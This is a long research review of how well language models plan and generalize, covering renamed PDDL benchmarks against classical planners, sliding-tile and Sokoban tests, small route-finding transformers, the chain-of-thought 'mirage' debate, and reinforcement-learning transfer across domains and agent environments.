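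Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. An established program checked every plan, and a task counted as solved only if each action was legal and the plan reached the goal, though the plan didn't have to be the shortest. For comparison, the researchers gave each task to three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. Earlier studies of language models mostly used LAMA, and the other two, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each won a track of the 2023 competition.

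The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

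The older models did as badly as Kambhampati's claim predicts. GPT-4.1, which does not write a long chain of thought before answering, failed every task it had solved with the original names when those names were replaced. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's much higher score to its training on problems that require reasoning. The claim was therefore roughly right about the models it described, but wrong if it meant that no language model could solve the renamed problems.

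Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes from two of the eight domains. It won by 44 tasks to 23 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and by 45 to 30 in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts at a gate. Solutions in both domains repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Over the other six domains, the planner led by 181 tasks to 156. The model was furthest behind in Rovers, which requires coordinating several planetary rovers, with 16 tasks to 31. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a badly pushed box can get permanently stuck, it solved 15 tasks to the planner's 22.

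A valid plan can also require less foresight than its length implies. Gemini's chains of thought show that in Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the target stacks. This always works and requires almost no comparison of possible futures. A long list of correct moves still shows that the model kept track of where everything was, which earlier models could not do even for short plans. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's, for an elevator, had 1,729.

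The drop after renaming shows that the models used the names when they had them, as a person would, but it doesn't show that they had no other method. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some tasks for that reason. Chance also matters, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after renaming than before, so a difference of a few tasks in one domain means little. The declines for GPT-5 (26%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41%) are too large to dismiss as chance.

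In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 problems in a domain called Grippers. Fast Downward and another classical planner, with five minutes per problem, solved between 15% and 65%. The researchers had chosen problems large enough to be difficult for the planners. Both domains have long been common in planning research, so the result is better evidence of how large a problem the model can handle than of how it would do with unfamiliar rules.

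### When the model recognizes the puzzle

Replacing a puzzle's names with random strings doesn't hide its structure. If objects move on a grid and one action shifts an object into the next cell, the puzzle is probably Sokoban. A model that works this out can use what it learned about Sokoban in training, which largely defeats the purpose of renaming.

Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought for signs that it recognized the renamed domains. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile, in which robots paint a floor, but never Childsnack, Spanner, Rovers or the elevator domain, Miconic. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognized, and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. If its success on renamed tasks had depended on recognizing the domain, the second total should have fallen much more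 than the first.

This is good evidence against the simplest retrieval explanation, that the model identifies the puzzle and then recalls how to solve it. But the model may have used a resemblance to a known puzzle without identifying it. All eight domains are also public, and new tasks generated from old rules still have the old structure. This evidence also comes from only one model. DeepSeek-R1 lost all ten of the Sokoban tasks it had solved and 16 of its 19 in Blocksworld, so it seems to have depended much more on names.

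### Studies that still find failure

A stricter test of retrieval changes the rules as well as the names. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds one sentence to ordinary planning problems. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to put the blue block on the red one. The standard plan takes four moves. The added sentence might say that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately afterwards. The new plan needs only two more moves, picking up the yellow block and putting it down again right after the red block is moved.

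Sentences like this often halved the scores. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, dropped by around 30%. Some of the added sentences made the problem impossible, and the models sometimes invented plans anyway, as o1-preview had.

The researchers also had the model only translate the problem into a formal language such as PDDL, and left the planning to a conventional solver. Extra sentences lowered these scores about as much as when the model did the planning itself. In renamed Blocksworld, where translation had still worked well, the extra sentences cut scores by two thirds or more. So at least part of the difficulty comes before planning begins, when the model has to turn an unusual instruction into a correct rule.

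Models do worse on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid of eight sliding tiles and one gap. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random puzzles to four models without access to code or other tools. The best model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved about 8% when the prompt contained only the rules, and 30% when the prompt also demonstrated a simple search method. Its score rose to 68% when they told it what its mistake was and how long the shortest solution would be, and let it continue from its last legal position up to three times.

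A prompt that demonstrated a search method raised GPT-5-Thinking's score, so its score with the bare prompt understated what it could do. But the model may have lacked that method until the prompt supplied it. The same demonstration lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In another experiment, a program listed the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the trial. GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. One reason may be that each prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model had to plan afresh each time. That would explain only some of the failure, because a model that found a shortest solution at each call would still get one move closer to the goal every time.

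*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Sokoban puzzles that require almost no planning. Each map is a row or column of text characters showing a corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to keep moving in one direction until the box reaches the goal. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B did well in short corridors, but their performance fell sharply when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

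Monti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to counting, since small errors in tracking position build up over a long corridor. When they gave GPT-5-mini a planning solver, its accuracy improved only modestly. In most of its failures, the PDDL file it wrote was valid but described a corridor of the wrong length. The model also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although turning a corridor on its side doesn't change the plan. SokoBench is therefore better evidence of trouble reading a map drawn in characters than of a limit on planning ahead.

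### Models, tools or task types

Differences between models can't fully explain the contrast between these failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Many of the models that failed are small or old, and no study that found failure tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the same model can also do much better in one study than in another. GPT-5 solved 205 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 large tasks in one attempt each, but in the 8-puzzle study it never got above 30% on first attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 tasks, and its best first-attempt score on the 8-puzzle was one in 50. Settings and versions may have differed between the studies, though probably not enough to account for gaps this large.

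Access to tools explains even less. The models that rivalled classical planners had no tools, and models that could hand the search to a solver still failed on long corridors and unusual constraints. A solver helps only if the model describes the problem to it correctly.

The type of task seems to matter more. In Spanner and Childsnack, repeating a short routine handles any number of nuts or children. In the 8-puzzle, putting one tile in place usually disturbs another, so a model has to look several moves ahead to know whether a step helps. The models' weak results in Sokoban and Rovers fit this explanation. Notation probably matters too, because a PDDL file names every location and lists which ones are connected, so a model never has to count characters to learn where a box is.

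The same model can look like a good planner in one study and a very poor one in another. The evidence suggests that this is mainly because the studies use different kinds of problem and different notation. No study has yet varied the model, the notation and the kind of problem one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement.

### Two separate planning abilities

A statistical analysis from July 2026 describes more precisely how tasks differ. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on a benchmark with eight kinds of planning question and 130 questions of each kind. One kind asks which actions are possible now, another asks what will be true after an action, and another asks which facts could ever become true. A fourth asks which facts must become true at some point in every plan. Planning researchers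 call these facts landmarks. In the delivery example, the package being inside the truck is a landmark.

The researchers then asked whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used the curve from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for abilities, and compared versions with one to four abilities. By the standard measures that weigh accuracy against complexity, the best version had two abilities and multiplied them:

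P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. Because the terms multiply, a model that is very weak in one ability will fail no matter how strong it is in the other. A version that added the abilities, so that strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, did hardly better than a version with only one ability.

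Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out what one action requires and changes, and structural enumeration is working out what can and cannot happen across all possible states. Larger models and longer chains of thought improved operational reasoning a great deal but left structural enumeration roughly unchanged. The researchers also tried software that had the model keep written lists of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use it, overall accuracy was no better than with an ordinary chain of thought.

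The researchers also looked for signs that the models had abilities they weren't showing. They trained a probe to predict from a network's activations whether a proposed answer was valid, then compared its predictions with the model's own answers. The probe was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. On questions about the result of an action, the probe reached 88%, and in 45% of cases it was right while the model was wrong. The network contained the information needed for these questions, but the model's answers often didn't reflect it. On questions about landmarks, and about whether an action could ever become possible, the probe reached only about 58%, which suggests that the models largely lacked the ability. Neither result is conclusive, because the network may not use the information the probe detected, and the probe could detect only information stored in a simple form.

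A second experiment gave the model Qwen3.5-27B some of the results it would otherwise have had to work out. Its accuracy on questions about which facts could become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when the prompt included a complete, verified list of reachable facts. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. The supplied information did not improve its answers about landmarks, and it raised accuracy on whether an action could ever become possible only from 6.9% to 10.0%. But a general memory aid raised the landmark score by more than 11 points. The two abilities are therefore probably less separate than the statistical model implies.

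Even so, it helps explain the conflicting results. A model can deliver a package by finding one legal sequence of actions, without knowing everything else the truck could have done. Recognizing an impossible goal requires that wider knowledge, and o1-preview was bad at it even in Blocksworld, where it solved almost all the solvable problems. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for complete plans, so their tests can't show whether newer models are better at recognizing impossible goals.

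The largest models in the July 2026 analysis have 27 billion parameters, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues accept that bigger or differently trained ones might not show the same plateau. They did not test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Testing those models on impossible problems with random names, like the set o1-preview mostly failed, would be an easy way to find out.

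## Small models trained to find routes, tested on new maps and longer routes

Researchers can avoid contamination by training a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know every example it has learned from and can test it on inputs that differ in one chosen respect. But a network trained only on grid maps or strings of letters is very unlike a commercial model.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, used this approach to separate two kinds of shift that planning tests often mix. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the shortest route between two points, then tested them separately on other maps and on longer routes. The models did well on other maps and much worse on longer routes.

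### Shortest routes on a grid

The training map was a grid of 50 by 40 points, with some connections between neighbouring points blocked. Each question gave a start and an end point, and the answer was a string of compass directions, such as "E S E E". The questions did not include the map, so the model had to have learned it beforehand.

Tong and colleagues first trained the model to predict ten million random walks over all the maps, including those reserved for testing, which taught it which points were connected. After this stage it could reach a destination without crossing a blocked connection, but it never took the shortest route. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes of up to 20 steps, all on the training map.

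The three test maps shared no points with the training map and had different layouts. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, a conference poster on the same kind of experiment, compares this to someone who learns to walk the shortest paths in New York and can do the same in Paris when given a map. However, the model had already seen random walks through the test maps, so only the task of finding shortest routes there was new.

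The researchers tested the models on longer routes by asking for routes of more than 20 steps, both on the test maps and between points on the training map that they had kept out of fine-tuning. An answer counted as correct only if no shorter route existed.

### Why longer routes failed

The best model found more than 90% of routes on new maps when the routes were no longer than those in training. On longer routes, its success rate fell steeply, by almost the same amount on the training map as on new maps.

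Some decline is unsurprising, since a longer route has more places to go wrong. Tong and colleagues therefore split each long route into two parts, both short enough to fall within the training range, and asked the model for each part separately. If B lies on a shortest route from A to C, then joining a shortest route from A to B to one from B to C gives a shortest route for the whole trip. The chance of getting the long route right is then:

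P(long) = P(long | both parts) · P(both parts) + P(long, but not both parts)

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, given that both parts are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The model solved the parts of the longer routes almost as often as the parts of the shorter ones, but it was much worse at producing the whole route, even when it could solve both parts. If the rate in the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have found about 71% of the 31–40 step routes instead of 53%. Tong and colleagues call this problem recursive instability.

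When a model solves every part of a problem but fails the whole, it may have an ability it isn't using. If someone had told this model where to split each route, it could have solved about 80% of the 31–40 step routes by answering two questions. But the experiment did not test whether the model could choose where to split, which is part of the task. The model also had to give the route without a chain of thought, so it could not write down a halfway point and work from there.

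A probe gave some evidence of how the model found shorter routes. The probe predicted the distance to the destination from the model's activations, in bands two steps wide, with up to 86% accuracy on a map that the probe had not been trained on. A model with a reliable estimate of distance can find a shortest route by always moving to a neighbouring point that is closer to the destination. This takes very little planning because the model doesn't have to compare whole routes.

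This could also explain the failures on longer routes, because fine-tuning included no distances above 20. But the researchers tested the probe only on distances up to 20, and they did not alter the activations to check whether the network used the estimate.

### What data, reinforcement learning and extra attempts changed

Variety in the training questions mattered more for transfer to new maps than variety in the answers. With the same small training budget, models had 94% success on new maps when trained on many questions with one answer each, and 82% when trained on fewer questions with 32 answers each.

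Success also depended on how much of the training map the questions covered. Pairing each point with many more destinations raised success from 8% to 29% when the questions used 4% of the map's points, and from 47% to 91% when they used 32%. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 math word problems. In one category, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems called for many different sets of operations, but only to 72% when there were fewer problems with ten solutions each.

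The models needed longer examples in training to find longer routes. Adding routes of 32 and 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding far more routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse.

The large gain shows that developers can extend the model's range with so few examples. It might also suggest a latent ability, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a rule for routes of any length. Once training includes 32-step routes, a 30-step route no longer tests the model on a length beyond those it has seen.

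Other studies also found that transfer depends on the lengths and tasks in the training data. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), all three model families lost between 40 and 59 percentage points when trained on small grid puzzles and tested on large ones. When trained on large puzzles and tested on small ones, two families lost 14 points or less and the third improved. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models that learned both to find the shortest path through a maze and to write out a search of it, including dead ends, could handle larger mazes than models that learned only one of these tasks.

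Tong and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. It never outperformed the best model trained on example answers, on either new maps or longer routes. But its performance stayed stable during long training, whereas repeated passes over the example answers eventually made performance worse.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check. In the grid experiment, a program could easily produce perfect answers for the model to copy. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images improved somewhat on routes longer than those in its reinforcement learning, while training on example answers helped much less. Reinforcement learning may therefore help with other models and tasks, even though it did not help in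 the grid experiment.

Tong and colleagues also had the model produce ten routes for each question, then took either the most common one or the shortest. This raised the success rate, but the rate still fell as routes got longer. That decline is some evidence against a hidden ability to find long routes, though ten attempts would miss a correct answer that the model produces only rarely.

### A shortcut that fits the training data

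A network can get every training example right with a rule that fails on new ones. Suppose it must accept strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and its training data contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A network that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

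Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use this example to explain what they mean by a shortcut. It is a rule that fits all the training data and is simpler than the intended rule. A preference for simple rules usually helps a learner. Suppose the learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples, and describing the intended rule takes k bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is then at most:

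(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.7%. The guarantee holds even if the learner has picked a shortcut, because it covers only inputs from the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues argue that a long written calculation offers many shortcuts. They compared two ways of training a model on the same calculations. An ordinary chain-of-thought model sees everything written so far, while a recursive language model opens a separate context for each subtask, sees only the text in that context, and returns only the answer.

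For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts, the recursive model opens one context for square(double(2)) and another inside it for double(2). The innermost context returns 4, the next squares it and returns 6, the last digit of 16, and the original context adds 1 to get 7.

Suppose every training expression has the form sub(add(double(x), c), c), which adds a number and then subtracts it. If x is 2 and c is 3, doubling gives 4, adding gives 7 and subtracting gives 4. The final answer always equals the result of doubling, so a model that sees the full trace can learn to copy that result. On sub(add(double(2), 3), 1), copying gives 4, but the correct answer is 6. When the recursive model does the subtraction, only the 7 has been returned to its context, so it cannot copy the 4.

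Yang and colleagues planted six shortcuts in their training data, including one that let the model copy an earlier result. The full-trace models scored at least 99.7% on familiar data. When the shortcut stopped working, their accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of their answers matched what the shortcut would have produced. The recursive models still scored between 86% and 99.7%.

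Another experiment had no planted shortcuts and used training traces of at most 595 tokens. On traces three to five times that length, the recursive model scored 92.4% and the full-trace model scored 10.1%, about what it would get by guessing a digit. On traces more than five times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model's score fell to 76.4%, because some of its subtasks were also longer than any in training.

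The planted shortcuts are strong evidence that full-trace models will use a shortcut when the data contains one. They don't prove that shortcuts caused the failures on long traces, or that Tong and colleagues' route-finder relied on one. The recursive model also had the advantage of training data that already divided each calculation into subtasks, which is hard to provide for everyday tasks.

Another way to handle longer problems is to reuse the same part of the network for every step. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested this by having models track a series of swaps. On series of 11 to 19 swaps, longer than any in training, a model that reused one block scored 90.6% and an ordinary transformer scored 28.1%. On 40 to 80 swaps, both scored close to zero. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that similar designs handled greater lengths on some tasks but failed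 on others.

### Whether chain of thought is a "mirage"

Tong and colleagues' models might have done better if they had written out their reasoning in a chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) claim that written reasoning works only on problems close to the training data. They trained small language models on puzzles that apply operations to four-letter strings. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and another moves the last letter to the front. The models write the result of each operation before giving their answer.

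The models perfectly solved the combinations of operations they had trained on, but almost never got a new combination entirely right. Sometimes they wrote the correct steps but gave the wrong final answer. At other times they gave the right answer after a wrong intermediate step, because these two operations give the same result in either order. ABCD becomes QNOP both ways, so a model that had practised only one order could still give the right answer for the other.

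Changing the length had a similar effect. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter strings completely right. They often added or removed letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage".

This was a harsh test of length because nothing in the training data indicated that length could vary. The models did better when the researchers grouped the training text so that its effective length varied. The paper also proves an upper limit on the error on new inputs, which rises as those inputs become less like the training data. This limit allows large errors on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't show that they must occur.

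In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects more broadly that we can learn little about large reasoning models from a network with only about 600,000 parameters. He also thinks the letter puzzles require only computation, because the model follows a fixed procedure and never has to abandon one approach for another. He adds that people, too, reason badly outside their own fields, and that the paper doesn't compare the model with them.

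Later experiments partly answer the objection about size. The current version of Zhao and colleagues' paper includes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that the researchers fine-tuned on the puzzles. Both pretrained models scored 100% on puzzles with two operations, the number they had trained on, but neither scored above 0.26% on puzzles with one or three. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters also did well on a visual task at the lengths it had trained on but failed at longer ones.

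A larger network is therefore not enough to fix the problem. But fine-tuning only on two-step puzzles may teach even a capable model to write two steps for every question. These experiments are good evidence about what models learn from narrow examples, but much weaker evidence about models trained on a wide range of problems.

Zhao and colleagues' opening example was also soon outdated. In it, a Gemini model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer the question easily. One question is weak evidence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on renamed planning tasks is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim.

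Goedecke's point about fixed procedures still applies, because neither study tested models that both write out their reasoning and choose between options, as reasoning models do. Tong and colleagues' models had to choose between options to find a route, but they did not write out their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning on a task that involved no such choices.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

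Large models can also be unreliable on problems that need very few steps. In the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has brothers and sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers doesn't make the problem harder or alter its structure.

*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus performed very poorly on this problem. The later journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), reports that accuracy varied widely between equally difficult versions of the problem. Many models scored close to zero despite high scores on standard benchmarks, and conventional language models often gave confident, plausible explanations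 for wrong answers. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied a lot.

The researchers used control problems of a similar form to rule out trouble reading sentences or numbers. They suggest that leaked test questions may explain why models with this weakness still score well on benchmarks, but they can't check which family puzzles the models had already seen. The models they name are well behind current ones, so newer models may be more consistent.

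These results make Goedecke's objection less convincing, because much larger models were also sensitive to changes that should not matter. A model that answers some versions correctly may have a sound method that it applies unreliably, or it may be using a shortcut, so the results don't show that the models lacked the ability to solve the problem. A model that repeats the number of brothers will be right when Alice has three brothers and two sisters, but wrong when she has four brothers and two sisters. A benchmark with only the first version would give that model full marks.

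## Reinforcement learning on one kind of task, tested on others

The two models that did clearly better on the questions about Alice's family, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, had been trained with reinforcement learning. Developers do much of this training on mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. Anyone who wants such a model to read contracts or shop on the web needs to know whether the gains carry over. In the small and mid-sized open models that researchers have tested, the gains carry over to similar tasks but often not to others, and some models get worse at tasks they weren't trained on.

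Researchers also disagree about whether the training gives a model a new ability or makes it more reliable at using one it already had.

### How a checkable answer trains a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem several times. A program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, without grading the individual reasoning steps. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

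A common version, GRPO, scores attempt i by comparing its reward Rᵢ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves.

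### Eighteen open models and three controlled ones

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after this kind of training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others.

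The averages are less reliable than they look because two programming models from one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, account for the whole average gain in a model's own domain. Without them, the average change there is about −0.2 points, and only 10 of the 18 models improved in their own domain at all. The version with 7 billion parameters went from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. But a smaller version of its starting model, with 3 billion parameters, already scored 67.3%, so the 0.5% probably reflects answers in a form the grading program couldn't read, and much of the gain came from better formatting. The paper also gives two different figures for this model's loss outside its own domain, 23.31 and 38.80 points.

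The 18 models differed in their starting points, training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took one reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained three copies, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain. None of the three improved significantly on the other two domains taken together.

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere, although it improved at programming. The copy trained on programming got significantly worse at the knowledge tests. The third copy, trained on knowledge questions, gained between 0.5 and 4.4 points on the four mathematics tests but did worse on the knowledge tests themselves. Its reward rose by 71% during training, so it was learning to answer its training questions, but this did not help it with other questions of broadly the same kind.

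Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the reasoning is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve problems from each domain, had another model label every step of its reasoning (as planning, calculation, checking and so on), and compared how often each kind of step appeared. Their measure was the Jeffreys divergence, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains:

J = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

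The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions. The low value for mathematics and programming fits the transfer from mathematics to programming. But the divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics but not the reverse.

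Changing the model affected the results more than changing the training algorithm, which made little difference. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 in other domains, both statistically significant. So losses outside the training domain are common but not inevitable. The controlled experiments used only very small models, and the largest model in the wider comparison, with 32 billion parameters, hardly changed in either direction.

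### Agents that shop, tidy and push boxes

An agent has to act, see what happened and act again, rather than answer in one reply, as on an exam question. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters separately in each of four simulated worlds, then tested each resulting agent in the other three. The worlds were a household full of objects (ALFWorld), a web shop, Sokoban with a single box, and a science laboratory. The researchers first trained the model briefly on example runs, because otherwise it almost never succeeded in the laboratory.

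The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Trained in | Household | Web shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up only) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Web shop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every agent got much better in the world it was trained in, but all twelve scores in unfamiliar worlds went down. When Liu and colleagues say that one kind of training generalizes better than another, they mean that it lowers these scores less.

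Written reasoning limited the loss of performance on other tasks. The household agent that reasoned in writing before each action still completed 30.5% of the web-shop tasks. One that trained and acted without written reasoning completed only 1.0%, though it had learned the household tasks nearly as well. In an earlier set of runs, which skipped the warm-up on examples, the household agent did slightly better on household tasks without reasoning (77% against 73%), but its web-shop score still collapsed. Liu and colleagues suggest that having to write out its reasoning makes an agent less likely to settle on shortcuts that work in only one environment.

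Another table in the paper gives 17.8% for what appears to be the same result as the 30.5%, although either figure is far above 1%. The paper also reports only one set of starting scores, and part of the collapse may come from removing written reasoning at test time, which could have hurt the model even before household training. Written reasoning didn't always help. An agent trained in the web shop scored 12.5% at Sokoban without it and 9.0% with it.

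Training in a realistic world did little to help agents in other worlds. The Sokoban agent did better in the laboratory than the household agent did, even though the household and the laboratory both involve picking up and using everyday objects. Liu and colleagues think it matters more how much information each state contains and how long and difficult the plans are. They treat this as suggestive because they had only four worlds to compare.

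They tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in training. For example, a household scene might include a remark about the colour of the wall, or a monitor showing a random shopping page. Training the web-shop agent with such distractions raised its household score from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is higher than its score before any web-shop training. The total score in unfamiliar worlds rose in all six comparisons, though some individual scores fell.

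The warm-up, which included web-shop runs but no Sokoban, reduced losses only on the tasks it covered. After Sokoban training, web-shop success fell by 56% in relative terms without the warm-up and by 11% with it. After web-shop training, Sokoban success rose by 2% without the warm-up and fell by 36% with it.

### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

A developer can't test a model on everything, and the studies above give little reason to think that a good result on one unfamiliar test predicts good results on the rest. Hu and colleagues' knowledge-trained copy improved by 2 points on a test of medical research questions and lost more than 10 on a financial one. Removing written reasoning from the web-shop agent raised one unfamiliar score and cut another from 17.0% to 4.5%.

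*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), examined the question directly, using ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers followed models through fine-tuning and recorded their scores on several out-of-distribution test sets along the way. Such scores tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task, so the researchers removed that effect with a partial correlation:

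r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x and y are the scores on two unfamiliar test sets and z is the score on familiar data. Suppose x and y correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with z at 0.9. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is then (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so familiar performance accounts for nearly all of the strong correlation between the two unfamiliar scores.

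The researchers found no general pattern. Whether results on two unfamiliar test sets were positively or negatively related depended heavily on the model. A claim that a training method "generalizes", if based on a single unfamiliar test, is therefore weak evidence of how the method will do on another.

### A good method that disappears on harder problems

Even within one kind of task, a model can learn a sound method and then abandon it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model an output and the code of the function that produced it, which turns one string of digits into another, and asked for several inputs that would give that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 31. The input's first digit must be 3 or 8 and its second 1 or 6, so the possible inputs are 31, 36, 81 and 86. Pang and Wang call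 this method derivation. A model could instead try 00, 01, 02 and so on, which they call enumeration.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 such functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers required, and tested it on six functions it hadn't seen. On problems of the same size, it was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of cases. The four harder tests required more answers, used longer outputs, combined these two changes, or used functions that change the length of the string. On three of them, the model used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy stayed above 80% when only the number of answers increased, but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. In most of its failures, the model kept listing candidates until it ran out of tokens.

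Enumeration scales badly, as a little arithmetic shows. Finding one of the correct inputs requires this much information:

D = log₂(number of candidates / number of correct answers)

For six digits and two correct answers, D is about 19 bits. For ten digits it is about 32 bits, which means roughly 10,000 times as many candidates per correct answer. A wrong guess eliminates one candidate, whereas working out that the first digit must be 3 or 8 eliminates four fifths of the candidates.

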